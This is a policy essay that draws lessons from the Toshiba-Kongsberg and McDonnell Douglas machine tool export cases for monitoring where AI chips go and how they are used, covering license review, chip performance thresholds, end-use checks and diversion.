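# Lessons from machine tool export enforcement for monitoring where AI chips go and what they are used for

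## What export monitoring has to establish

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. The American system began with the Export Control Act of 1949. *Digitizing Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the United States and its NATO allies originally wanted to keep technology with military value away from the Soviet Union. Until 1994 the allies aligned their controls through the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), whose best-known failure was the Toshiba sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now handles licensing and much of the enforcement in the United States.

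Much of what BIS licenses is dual-use. The International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses Navigating Issues and Resources* applies that term to items with "both commercial and military or proliferation applications", where proliferation means the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Banning all exports of such goods would block a great deal of harmless trade, so a government often allows them on certain conditions and then has to find out whether the buyer keeps to them. Diversion occurs when an exported item moves to a place, a user or a use that its license or the law does not allow.

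### Why a milling machine and a chip both need a license

A machine tool shapes metal, usually by cutting it away. Under numerical control (NC), a computer controls the cut by following a stored part program. Each direction of movement it controls is called an axis. A three-axis machine moves the cutter left and right, back and forth, and up and down. A five-axis machine can also tilt and turn the cutter or the workpiece, so it can follow a curved surface that a three-axis machine could reach only in stages.

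Machine tools can make parts for both bombers and airliners. GAO's *Export Controls* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes machines that the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas sold to a Chinese state company for making airliner parts. The machines had earlier made parts for the B-1 bomber, the C-17 military transport and the Peacekeeper missile. Five-axis machines also make dies for car body panels and molds for consumer products.

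Both goods appear on the control list in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Entry 2B001 covers milling machines that steer five or more axes at once and have an axis that returns closely enough to the same point when approaching from the same side. The limit is 0.9 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) for an axis shorter than one meter, 1.4 for one between one and four meters, and 6 for anything longer. The government controls these machines for reasons of national security, nuclear nonproliferation and anti-terrorism. The entry excludes special-purpose machines, such as those that can make only crankshafts or only dental prostheses.

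An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of AI models, most of which consists of multiplying numbers and adding up the results. A training run, the computation that produces a model, repeats that arithmetic on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Entry 3A090 rates a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

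The factor of 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. A chip that performs 150 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which puts it in the entry's top tier. A chip that scores 1,600 also qualifies for that tier if its performance density (TPP divided by the area of its processor silicon in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. Ten thousand chips scoring 4,800, running at their theoretical peak for thirty days, would carry out about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), though real runs fall short of the peak.

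The military concern about chips is less tangible than the concern about missile parts. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) describes a risk that advanced semiconductors could help China develop military systems that run on AI. Ordinary cloud customers also want these chips.

The export control entries for machine tools and AI chips both classify hardware by capability, because nobody can tell from the hardware what a buyer will use it for. The capability figures come largely from the manufacturer. The machine tool entry refers to the manufacturer's technical specifications, and the chip entry uses the highest performance the manufacturer claims.

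### One export, from classification to inspection

Suppose an American company wants to sell a five-axis milling machine to a foreign firm that makes airliner parts. The company first classifies the machine by matching it to an entry on the control list. If it is unsure which entry applies, it can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer under *Part 750*, the regulations on license applications. The company then checks the entry's reasons for control against a chart of countries to see whether it needs a license for this destination.

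According to the National Law Review, a typical export license application identifies the exporter and gives the machine's specifications, quantity and value. It names the end user and the other recipients, with their addresses, owners and line of business. It also states what the machine is for, often with a certificate signed by the end user. The applicant includes contracts, purchase orders and data sheets as supporting documents.

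BIS registers the application and has nine days to send it back, decide it or refer it to other departments. Defense looks mainly at national security, Energy at nuclear risk, and State at a longer list that includes missile technology and sanctions. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee and, if still unresolved, to an Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting several kinds of delay.

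When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to license an export, it may consider the results of a pre-license check. US officials investigate the foreign buyer, usually by visiting it, to establish whether it is who it claims to be and whether the application is accurate. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS considers that too.

The departments may agree to the sale only if the license carries conditions, such as a limit on use, a reporting requirement, or a right of inspection. Officials told CSIS that some early machine tool licenses restricted what the machine could make and required the end user to print a record of the machine's activity as it ran. The printouts went to BIS, where they awaited review. However, officials at the reviewing departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting anyone. BIS replied that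 those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard provisions.

A BIS license covers only the item, end uses and parties in the application. The exporter must tell the buyer which license conditions the buyer has to meet, and then ships the machine. Customs officers can still stop a physical product at the port. BIS grants licenses "in reliance on representations the applicant made", so a false statement or a concealed material fact makes the license void from the day of issue. This is a strong penalty, but it can be enforced only if someone discovers the false statement or concealed fact.

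After delivery, officials may visit the buyer to see whether it is using the machine as the license allows. These visits are called post-shipment verifications, and the term "end-use check" covers both them and pre-license checks. If something is wrong, BIS special agents investigate and can seek criminal or administrative penalties. According to GAO, the bureau had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, including 247 in export enforcement and 218 in the branch that handles licenses. Staff in those positions deal with every kind of dual-use item.

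### Four questions

Every step in that sequence helps answer at least one of four questions: what the item is, where it is, who controls it, and what it is doing.

Monitoring has to establish what the item is, based on measurable specifications such as a machine tool's number of axes and its accuracy in micrometers, or a chip's total processing performance (TPP). The exporter supplies this description, and BIS sometimes requires independent verification. In January 2026 the bureau began to consider, case by case, exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment before it leaves, to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.

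The license application gives an address for the item, but this only loosely establishes where the item is, because BIS's general rules allow a buyer to change its address within the same country without notifying the bureau.

Monitoring has to establish who controls an AI chip as well as who owns it. A machine tool needs someone on site to load metal and take out the finished part, but the person using an AI chip may rent it over a network from another continent. Applicants under the H200 rule therefore have to list remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia or six other places. In November 2026 BIS turned to data centers elsewhere. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes an interim final rule that increases scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centers. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack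 Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that sellers would newly need licenses for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The aim is to keep Chinese customers from remotely using computing capacity there.

The government often most wants to know what an exported item is being used for. With a machine tool, the parts on the shop floor may show this. CSIS gives the example of wing spars, the long beams inside a wing. Engineers who see them in person can tell whether they belong to a civilian or a military aircraft, which would be harder to judge from a stream of data alone. An AI training run produces no physical part that engineers could inspect in this way.

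Monitoring can establish where a chip is without establishing who controls it or what it is computing. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a Tech Policy Press opinion piece against compulsory tracking, gives the hypothetical example of a chip in a server in Singapore. The chip might be running regional cloud services for an American company, or it might be part of a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. An accurate location report would be the same in both cases. A signal from the right building also would not prove that the hardware inside matches the license.

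### How the two goods differ

A five-axis machine weighs tons, and moving one takes riggers and a heavy truck. Some are so large that the control list has a separate accuracy limit for axes of four meters or more. A chip exactly on both of the list's thresholds, with a TPP of 4,800 and a performance density of 5.92, works out to about 811 square millimeters of processor silicon, the area of a square less than three centimeters on a side. Packaging and a circuit board make it bulkier, but one person can still carry it.

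The quantities differ just as sharply. McDonnell Douglas applied to send 32 machine tools to China, and GAO counted 19 that needed individual licenses. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) covers licenses that BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026, all for chips from Nvidia and AMD. The records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", so they do not establish that any chips arrived. The exact ratio is meaningless because one figure covers a single sale of used equipment and the other covers half a year of licensing for one destination. Still, an official could check the serial numbers on 19 machines in person, which would be much harder to do for 879,000 chips.

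Several firms may handle a chip between its maker and its user. In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that a chip's designer often does not sell it directly to the user. The chip may go first to the company that builds the servers, then to a distributor, then to a reseller. Each transaction is a chance for diversion, and by one estimate diversion took over 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The McDonnell Douglas sale was more direct, from one large company to the purchasing arm of China's aviation industry. But machine tools have dealers too, and McDonnell Douglas was reselling machines it had owned, so their makers were not the exporters.

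Machine tools can be sold second-hand because they last. The ones that went to China were between 9 and 26 years old, according to the seller. AI chips have no comparable record, because the United States has restricted them only since 2022. Newer chips may make an old one uneconomic well before it fails, but that may not matter to a buyer who cannot get newer ones.

Over its long life, a machine tool needs spare parts and service, and its owner may have to go back to the maker for them. *Classification Details*, a copy of part of the control list, shows that software that lets a device coordinate more than four axes at once is also controlled. A chip has few parts that an owner could replace, so any lasting dependence on the maker would have to come from software. The maker's leverage would depend on how long the owner can manage with the code already installed.

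Network connection is the least settled of these comparisons. An NC machine can cut from its stored program without an outside connection, although CSIS notes that tracking hardware is already common in machine tools. Chips in a training run must constantly exchange data with each other, but the cluster can do this without being connected to the internet. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory location checks on exported chips, accepts that some data centers are "air-gapped" and proposes periodic on-site audits for them.

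## The Toshiba and Kongsberg sale to the Soviet Union

In the Toshiba sale, a Japanese and a Norwegian company gave their governments a false description of the goods, and more than four years passed before anyone told the authorities.

### CoCom and its papers

CoCom began work in Paris on January 1, 1950, without a treaty. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls it a "gentlemen's agreement" between the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Its members kept three secret lists, covering nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country generally had to ask for an exception, which needed unanimous consent. But each government decided whether to bring an export before the committee, and CoCom had no penalty for members that acted without its consent.

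In the early 1980s, a company could sell the Soviet Union a numerical controller that steered up to two axes at once, provided it was not a programmable computer, according to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies. A three-axis controller needed special permission, which Western governments commonly gave.

For a controlled shipment between countries, the buyer's government issued an import certificate and a delivery verification. Together, these assured the exporting government that the importer would receive the goods and would not re-export them without approval. The buyer might also have to sign a declaration stating what the goods were for and promising not to send them on to a forbidden country.

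These documents were mainly meant to stop goods from being shipped to a friendly country and then on to the Eastern bloc. They did not show whether a crate held the machine named on the form. Governments also did not always require them. Until 1976, Norwegian officials believed that a maker of components did not need an import certificate. Even after a CoCom meeting established that it did, they did not require one for controllers going to a French machine builder.

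### The order for four propeller machines

According to Wrubel, the Soviet Union placed the order because it had learned from John Walker's spy ring that the United States was tracking its submarines by the sound of their propellers. Walker was an American navy man who passed secrets to the KGB. A smoother and more exactly shaped blade makes less noise, and cutting one requires a large machine that can follow a twisted surface.

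In late 1979 or early 1980 (accounts differ), the Soviet trade organization Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a toolmaker just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation. The machine on offer, the MBP-110, stood two stories high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes, controlled nine axes at once and could cut propellers up to 11 meters across. Four would cost about $17 million.

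According to Wicken, the Soviet negotiators said openly that they wanted equipment above the CoCom limit. They also insisted on controllers from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, which had recently delivered a large order to a Soviet plant at Volgodonsk. Kongsberg's computer division had rarely made a profit and was under threat of closure. Bernard Green, the British salesman who led its side of the talks, later said that Kongsberg would have lost the order if it had kept to the rules.

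Wako Koeki then took a less visible role because it traded with Vietnam and export control officials were already watching it. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses and Toshiba Machine's usual export broker, became the exporter of record instead. Toshiba Machine admitted that it used C. Itoh to avoid suspicion. C. Itoh seems not to have known about the deception, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, which covers the findings of two law firms that Toshiba Corporation hired.

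The parties negotiated five contracts in 1981. Tekmashimport bought four milling machines from C. Itoh, with service and spare parts for five years. The contract did not specify the model. Tekmashimport also bought an NC-2000 controller and a service agreement from Kongsberg's trading company. In a separate contract with Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg agreed to send the controllers to Japan so that Toshiba could fit them before C. Itoh shipped the machines. In the other two contracts, Toshiba and Kongsberg each promised Wako Koeki a finder's fee.

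### Nine axes declared as two

On May 19, 1981, Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) for a permit. It described the machine as a two-axis TDP 70/110 for use by an electric power utility in Leningrad. Toshiba's catalogue contained the MBP-110, but its sales brochures did not list a TDP 70/110. Wrubel reports that no MITI inspector questioned the application, and that no Japanese official discovered that the company had shipped a different machine from the one on the permit.

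MITI alone decided on export licenses in Japan, and its main business was promoting trade. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that reviewed the Japanese system about three years after the scandal, found that it had rested largely on trust. Officials trusted companies to file truthfully, and companies trusted officials to decide quickly. MITI found Toshiba's application in order but did not compare it with the company's own brochures. Doing so would have taken little effort and would at least have raised the question of why Toshiba was exporting a model it did not advertise. Wrubel also cites Japanese press reports that a MITI official had written Toshiba a memo on ways around the CoCom rules. These are only press reports, but if they are right, the ministry did worse than trust companies too readily.

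Before the Toshiba order, Kongsberg had created the NC2000, a weaker version of its CNC2000 controller, for Eastern Europe. In August 1977 it gave Norway's Trade Ministry a product list with a note that the embargo did not cover the new model. Wicken found that later applications referred back to this list and left out how many axes each unit could steer. For the Toshiba order, the company knowingly gave the ministry false information. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) adds that a Kongsberg representative presented the controllers as equipment for less sophisticated machinery. The units that went to Japan were called NC2000s but steered nine axes.

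According to Wicken, customs services in Norway, Japan and the United States were not equipped to physically inspect outgoing goods, so control depended on the exporter's honesty and paperwork.

Inspecting the machines at a Japanese dock might not have exposed the lie. Toshiba's investigators found that the two companies had altered the machines to a lower specification before shipping and had renamed them "vertical boring and drilling machines". Kongsberg employees restored the full capability in Leningrad. After that, an engineer watching one of the machines at work could have seen that it moved in far more than two directions at once. The engineer could also have seen that it was working on a ship's propeller in the Baltic Shipyard, which did not fit the claim that the machines were for an electric utility.

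### Who saw the machines

Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to inspect the four machines before shipment, and engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to the Soviet Union over eighteen months to install them. Neither of the governments that had licensed the export sent anyone to see them.

The location of the four machines is still disputed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* gives the account of Kumagai, the head of Wako Koeki's Moscow office, who went along as interpreter. He saw two machines go into the Baltic Shipyard, which he said built only surface ships. He believed the Soviets were installing the other two at the nearby United Admiralty yard, which built submarines. He said Soviet technicians watched each day's work, repeated it elsewhere at night and came back exhausted in the morning. King's College London places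 all four machines at the Baltic yard but notes the later dispute.

Toshiba Machine made a second sale without Kongsberg, of four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million, which brought the total to eight machines. It called them "drilling machines", and MITI again let them through without question. Sources agree on the number of machines but not on the date. Wrubel and the Christian Science Monitor put the export in 1984, while King's College London lists April 1983. King's College London is most likely giving contract dates, because it also lists the nine-axis machines under April 1981, when Kongsberg signed, though they did not ship until 1983. If so, Toshiba agreed to the second sale in April 1983 and shipped the machines in 1984.

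### A letter from Moscow

Kumagai, whom Wako Koeki had dismissed, exposed the sale, and the licensing system played no part. According to the Japanese account, he threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid him. Nobody did, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the letter went to MITI instead, but the two versions are easy to reconcile because Wicken reports that CoCom told Japan about the letter that same month.

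Pentagon officials said instead that they had pieced the deception together from a series of clues. King's College London mentions a version in which the first clue was that the submarines had become harder to hear. Both accounts may be partly true. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's internal journal whose author's name the agency has removed, does not mention the letter. Its chronology begins in early to mid-1986, with intelligence that the Soviets had acquired a large number of significant machine tools. Kumagai wrote before then, so the letter may have come first, but that would not prove that it prompted the intelligence.

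According to the same chronology, the United States presented its intelligence to Japan in the first half of 1986, and Japan denied the allegations. In December 1986 Fred Ikle, an under secretary of defense, brought the Japanese government fuller evidence, which it rejected based on information from Toshiba. The following month American officials presented their evidence against both companies at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Japan denied the allegations again before admitting the violation between May and July 1987.

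MITI had opened an inquiry in early 1986, but Toshiba Machine's employees destroyed documents and lied, apparently with their president's approval, and the ministry closed the inquiry. It reopened the matter after the Washington Times broke the story in March 1987, and received more false statements, this time stamped with the president's seal. That changed only on April 30, when police raided 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes and took away two roomfuls of evidence, according to the chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987).

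After the American accusation, Norway's Trade Ministry reviewed Kongsberg's export applications and found no sign that the company had broken the rules. Kongsberg had written the applications itself, so they would not have revealed a breach. Police who searched the company's archives and questioned its staff confirmed the accusation within weeks.

The Norwegian police then examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, and found that 112 broke the CoCom rules. That number overstates the harm, because by Wicken's count only 17 units gave the Soviet Union something the rules would not have allowed. Four of those were for Toshiba's nine-axis machines and ten were for five-axis machines from the French builder Forest Line. Wicken points out that 32 of the 112 were early models sold before CoCom had settled whether its rules covered them. Another 55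 steered three axes, and he notes that Kongsberg could probably have obtained licenses for them if it had asked.

Intelligence also had weaknesses as a means of detection. One senior Pentagon official at first told the CIA that he knew Kongsberg and that it was clean. Another wanted the agency to report only what it could prove in court, which would have excluded much of what it knew. According to the CIA author, officials also used the intelligence for their own purposes. Defense officials leaked it to argue for more submarine funding, and members of Congress used it in their trade dispute with Japan.

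### How much damage the sale did

The most quoted damage figures came from an unnamed Pentagon source in Tokyo, who was describing a secret assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency and Naval Intelligence. The source said the sale had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years, and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion on antisubmarine warfare over the next 15 to 20 years to compensate. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) cites a much lower estimate of $8 billion, and King's College London found allegations ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

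The Pentagon's figure is the cost of catching up with quieter submarines, so it measures the damage from the sale only if the machines made the submarines quiet. The dates cast doubt on that. The Japanese defense critic Hideo Aoki wrote that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter from around 1980, while Toshiba first exported its machines in 1982 or 1983. Norman Polmar, an American naval analyst, pointed to the first Akula, one of the new quiet attack submarines, which was in the water by mid-1984 at the latest. According to Kumagai, the Soviets did not have the machines installed and fully tested until that autumn. Polmar thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had any effect on the latest class.

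American officials revised their account of how the Soviets used the machines, which made the timing harder to explain. Wrubel notes that they first linked the nine-axis machines to submarine propellers, then came to believe that the Soviets used those machines for aircraft carriers and the five-axis machines for submarines. But the five-axis machines were sold later, and according to King's College London, they were not all operational until late 1984.

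Toshiba argued that the Soviets already had the technology. Its employees reported seeing French propeller milling machines in the Soviet Union when they installed Toshiba's. An American government source replied, in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". But the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* noted that by March 1988 US authorities had made conflicting statements about whether the quieting came before or after the sale. Wicken's findings support Toshiba on the narrower point that the Soviets already had the technology. Between 1974 and 1976 Kongsberg supplied controllers for French five-axis machines to several Soviet customers, including the Baltic Shipyard, mostly for cutting propellers, propeller models and turbine blades.

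Wicken also collected evidence that the quieting was gradual. Researchers at Norway's defense research establishment said that small improvements had halved the noise of Soviet submarines every three years since the late 1960s. American politicians claimed that the Toshiba machines had cut it to one twentieth. That reduction is a little over four halvings, which would take about 13 years at the Norwegian rate without the Toshiba machines. Propellers are only one source of noise, along with machinery and the flow of water past the hull, and Wicken judged that machinery was the main source in nuclear submarines. He acknowledges that he relied on public sources for a highly secret subject.

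The sale still caused a real military loss. Norwegian and American specialists seem to have agreed that Soviet industry could already make quiet propellers by casting them and finishing them by hand, much as American yards still did. But handwork is slow, and the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines. Numerically controlled machines would let it produce good propellers faster and in larger numbers. Polmar expected the same in the long run, along with propellers that were cheaper and "possibly quieter." The sale most likely sped up a program that was already well under way, but nobody showed that the loss was worth anything like $30 billion.

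### Penalties and reforms

The discovery came so late that time limits on prosecution protected most of the people involved. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences of ten months and one year. It convicted them only for parts and software supplied after the original sale, because the three-year limit on prosecuting the sale of the eight machines had run out before the arrests. In Norway the limit was two years. Investigators there declared their work over as of June 3, 1987, with one of eight suspects charged, and the limit on export control violations expired the next day. Breaking the CoCom rules was not itself a crime in Norway, so the first charge, against Green, was for giving the licensing authorities false information.

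Administrative penalties hurt the companies more. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trade with 14 communist countries for a year, which King's College London values at over $100 million. Japan also barred C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to those countries for three months and sent Wako Koeki a warning. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, followed by the chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and ended all support for equipment already delivered.

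The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions because it thought they would discourage allies from cooperating, and the trade act of August 1988 contained a weaker version. According to Bown, the sanctions were weakened partly because the American military depended on the companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missile. The act also allowed the United States to punish foreign firms for future CoCom violations and to sue them for the cost of restoring military readiness. Bown sees a perverse incentive in this, because heavier penalties would make allies less willing to add new products to CoCom's control list.

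Japan substantially strengthened its export controls after the sale. A Tokyo court had ruled in 1969 that MITI could restrict exports only for economic reasons, but the ministry had kept applying CoCom's rules. A 1987 amendment gave it authority to restrict exports for international security. The amendment also raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, lengthened the time limit for prosecution to match, and made attempted violations punishable. MITI increased its export control staff from 40 to 103. It began to screen applications up to three times, and a council of senior officials met weekly to review the most sensitive goods, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*. About 2,200 companies set up internal compliance programs. Norway proposed a ten-year time limit for prosecution, random checks of companies' internal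 procedures, and five to ten export control specialists for its customs service.

Most of these changes made it harder or riskier to get a false application past the licensing office, but did much less to detect one that had got through. The main failure in the Toshiba case was a false classification that no later check could expose. MITI licensed a two-axis machine for Leningrad, and its records showed that one had gone there. A site visit like those American officials make in end-use checks could have corrected those records. Japanese makers later fitted relocation detectors to stop a machine from working if someone had moved it, but these would not have helped, because the makers in this case took part in the deception. Yet the Nomos Corporation found that even after the reforms, Japan's formal authority over goods ended once they left the country. At most, the government could encourage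 sellers to include a contract term requiring buyers to ask before re-exporting.

Other Japanese exporters besides Toshiba Machine also put false labels on their goods. The National Academies' *Punishment of Foreign Exchange Law COCOM-related Export Violations* (1990) lists five cases that Japan punished in 1988 and 1989. In three of them, companies had sent electronics or metal wire to China or East Germany as the personal belongings of staff on business trips, in one case 12 times over seven years. Those shipments predate the reforms, so they are evidence of how common the practice was rather than of how well the new rules worked.

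In August 2008, long after the reforms, Japanese police raided Horkos, a toolmaker in Hiroshima Prefecture. Lewis (2008), in *Japnese Bust Export Violator*, quotes a news report that police suspected the company of declaring machining centers as a lower grade that needed no export approval and shipping them to South Korea in 2004. High-end machines of this type can make parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The alleged method, describing a tool as less capable than it is to avoid licensing, was the one Toshiba Machine had used. Four years after the shipment, police could not say where the machines were. They said the Korean buyer had no part in weapons development but might have resold the tools, possibly to North Korea or the Middle East, which Lewis thought sounded like speculation.

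## License conditions on McDonnell Douglas machine tools sold to China

Japan had no formal authority over Toshiba's milling machines once they had left the country. In September 1994, the US Commerce Department licensed McDonnell Douglas's sale of 19 machine tools to the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC), a state company that purchased for both military and civil aviation. To try to keep some control after shipment, the department attached 14 conditions on where CATIC could put the machines, what it could make on them and who could inspect them. Six months later, six of the machines were at a factory that made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles.

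### A buyer without a building

The sale was secondary to a much larger deal. In 1992 McDonnell Douglas and CATIC had agreed to build 40 airliners in China for its domestic trunk routes, with Chinese factories making about 75 percent of the airframe. This Trunkliner program was worth about $1 billion. CATIC also bought $5.4 million of equipment from a plant that McDonnell Douglas was closing in Columbus, Ohio. *Absurd Logic*, part of the Chinese government's 1999 reply to accusations from Congress, puts the purchase at more than 200 items. According to Boeing (1999), by then the owner of McDonnell Douglas, these included many desks, chairs and shelves, and the machine tools that needed licenses accounted for only about $1.4 million of the price.

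McDonnell Douglas had more at stake than the machine tool sale. In September 1993 CATIC wrote to the company that the success of the purchase would have "a big influence" on the Trunkliner program. *United States of America v. Robert Hitt* (2001), a D.C. Circuit ruling in the criminal case that followed, describes a contract that also gave the company reason to hurry. If McDonnell Douglas failed to get the licenses, it had to buy the tools back, and it had to pay for storing any that were still unlicensed on July 5, 1994. McDonnell Douglas told the government where the tools would go, but it did not control where they went because CATIC packed and shipped them.

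GAO counted ten five-axis machines among the 19. The others were one four-axis machine, five three-axis milling machines, two coordinate measuring machines (which check a part's dimensions) and a hydraulic stretch press (which forms sheet metal over a mold). The Chinese table of the same 19 machines lists seven five-axis machines and four with four axes. The difference matters because Defense Department officials worried most about the five-axis machines.

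McDonnell Douglas applied for the licenses on May 26, 1994. It told the government that CATIC would install the machines in a new machining center in Beijing, that construction would begin in October, and that the center would start making parts 14 months later. Commerce did not do a pre-license check because the center had not been built. Its officials told GAO that they had approved machine tools for unbuilt factories before, since large machines are easier to install during construction, but they could not readily give an example.

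On September 13 the US embassy in Beijing obtained a written assurance from a senior CATIC official about the use of the machines. The embassy also reported by cable that CATIC had not decided where to build the center, which might go near Beijing or at an aircraft company in another city. Commerce issued the licenses the next day. It could not later document how it had dealt with the undecided location, and Defense officials said they never received the cable.

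The need for the machines was also in doubt. In May 1994, the month of the license applications, McDonnell Douglas and CATIC agreed in principle to change the program so that China would build 20 of the 40 airliners and buy the other 20 from California. Defense officials learned of the possible cut from press reports in July. In August the company assured them that it had "a firm binding contract" for 40. That contract was still formally in force, because the two sides did not sign the final amendment until November 4.

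The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the machines provided more capacity than even 40 airliners required. McDonnell Douglas answered that many of the machines made specific parts, so the factories would need them whether they built one aircraft or 100. Both could be right, because a factory may need a machine that sits idle most of the week. The Pentagon was worried about that idle time. GAO added that the 20 American-built aircraft would get most of their parts from existing suppliers, which left less work for the machines in China.

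Commerce considered the risk of diversion low because the machines were old, other countries sold similar or better ones, and McDonnell Douglas planned to keep staff at the center for at least four years. Defense officials replied that an old machine tool may perform as well as a new one. The Navy, the Air Force, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Intelligence Agency each objected strongly at first or recommended denial.

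Defense officials agreed to the licenses once conditions were attached. Several told GAO that conditions were their best strategy because they expected the licenses to be approved anyway. Congressman Solomon's *U.S. Security Was Sold to Support President Clinton's Reelection* (1997) reprinted a New York Times report in which Admiral Bill Center, who had represented the Joint Chiefs, gave another reason: "if McDonnell Douglas didn't sell it, others would". The conditions thus served partly to secure agreement among departments. Commerce had first proposed only that the machine tools be restricted to commercial aircraft production and that the seller provide a certificate every six months.

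### The 14 conditions

The licenses allowed CATIC to use the machines only for the Trunkliner and for "offset" work, meaning parts for the aircraft that McDonnell Douglas built in the United States. They prohibited military and nuclear users and uses. They also barred CATIC from exporting controlled parts made on the machines to Libya, Cuba or North Korea.

The departments also allowed CATIC to load and run part programs, which steer the cutter, only for authorized parts. Where applicable, the controller had to be modified to require a password, which would be given only to authorized personnel and only for authorized parts. This condition came closest to controlling what the machines made. But CATIC would be running the factory, and the wording that GAO prints does not specify who would issue the passwords or check that a program cut the part on its label.

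The license conditions also required CATIC to install the machines at the machining center and McDonnell Douglas to certify in writing that they were installed there. If the center was not ready when the machines arrived, CATIC had to store them all in one facility open to inspection. McDonnell Douglas had to tell the US government where that facility was and report any move. CATIC also needed the government's written approval to resell, transfer or re-export anything.

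Each machine had to have an hour meter, a simple device that adds up operating time. Someone at the plant had to record the reading in a production logbook every day, and the logbook had to go to the Defense Department and Commerce's Office of Export Enforcement every quarter.

The license conditions made McDonnell Douglas responsible for most of the checking. For two years after installation, the company had to report quarterly on whether CATIC was using the machines as approved and on any discrepancies involving the meters or passwords. Its representative could inspect the machines wherever they were, during working hours and whenever they were running. Employees and contractors who visited for other reasons had to report what they saw, and any unauthorized use immediately. The U.S. government also planned to visit after installation, under arrangements with the Chinese government.

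McDonnell Douglas also had to give notice of any change to the contract for 40 aircraft. If the order was cut, the licenses would remain valid and CATIC would still be limited to using the machines for the Trunkliner and offset work. The US government would consider the spare capacity when reviewing later Chinese applications for machine tools. The condition therefore did not address spare capacity in the machines already sold, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned about.

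The remaining conditions were largely administrative. They limited the transfer of technical data, required McDonnell Douglas to tell the end user about all the conditions, and made the licenses depend on the assurance the embassy obtained on September 13.

### Six machines in Nanchang

The first shipment left on November 12, 1994, 59 days after Commerce issued the licenses and eight days after the companies signed the agreement to cut the number of aircraft to 20. By February 18, 1995, CATIC had shipped 15 machines. The other four were five-axis gantry profilers, large machines that make structural pieces such as wing spars. CATIC had leased them to Monitor Aerospace, a supplier in New York State.

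McDonnell Douglas took an inventory on March 24 and found nine machines at two sites in Tianjin, a port near Beijing. The other six were hundreds of miles to the south at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which had no part in the Trunkliner program. Those six were a five-axis machine, three three-axis machines, a coordinate measuring machine and the stretch press.

| Date | Event | Days since the inventory |
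|---|---|---|
| March 24, 1995 | McDonnell Douglas takes its inventory | 0 |
| April 4, 1995 | McDonnell Douglas reports in writing to Commerce and Defense | 11 |
| Mid-May 1995 | Commerce suspends the licenses for the four profilers and asks for storage at a single site in Tianjin | about 53 |
| August 23, 1995 | McDonnell Douglas visits Nanchang and finds the stretch press out of its crates | 152 |
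| November 7, 1995 | Commerce opens a formal investigation | 228 |
| January 31, 1996 | McDonnell Douglas reports that five of the six machines are in Shanghai | 313 |
| April 23, 1996 | A US embassy official inspects the crates in Shanghai | 396 |
| August 5, 1996 | The last pieces of the stretch press reach Shanghai | 500 |

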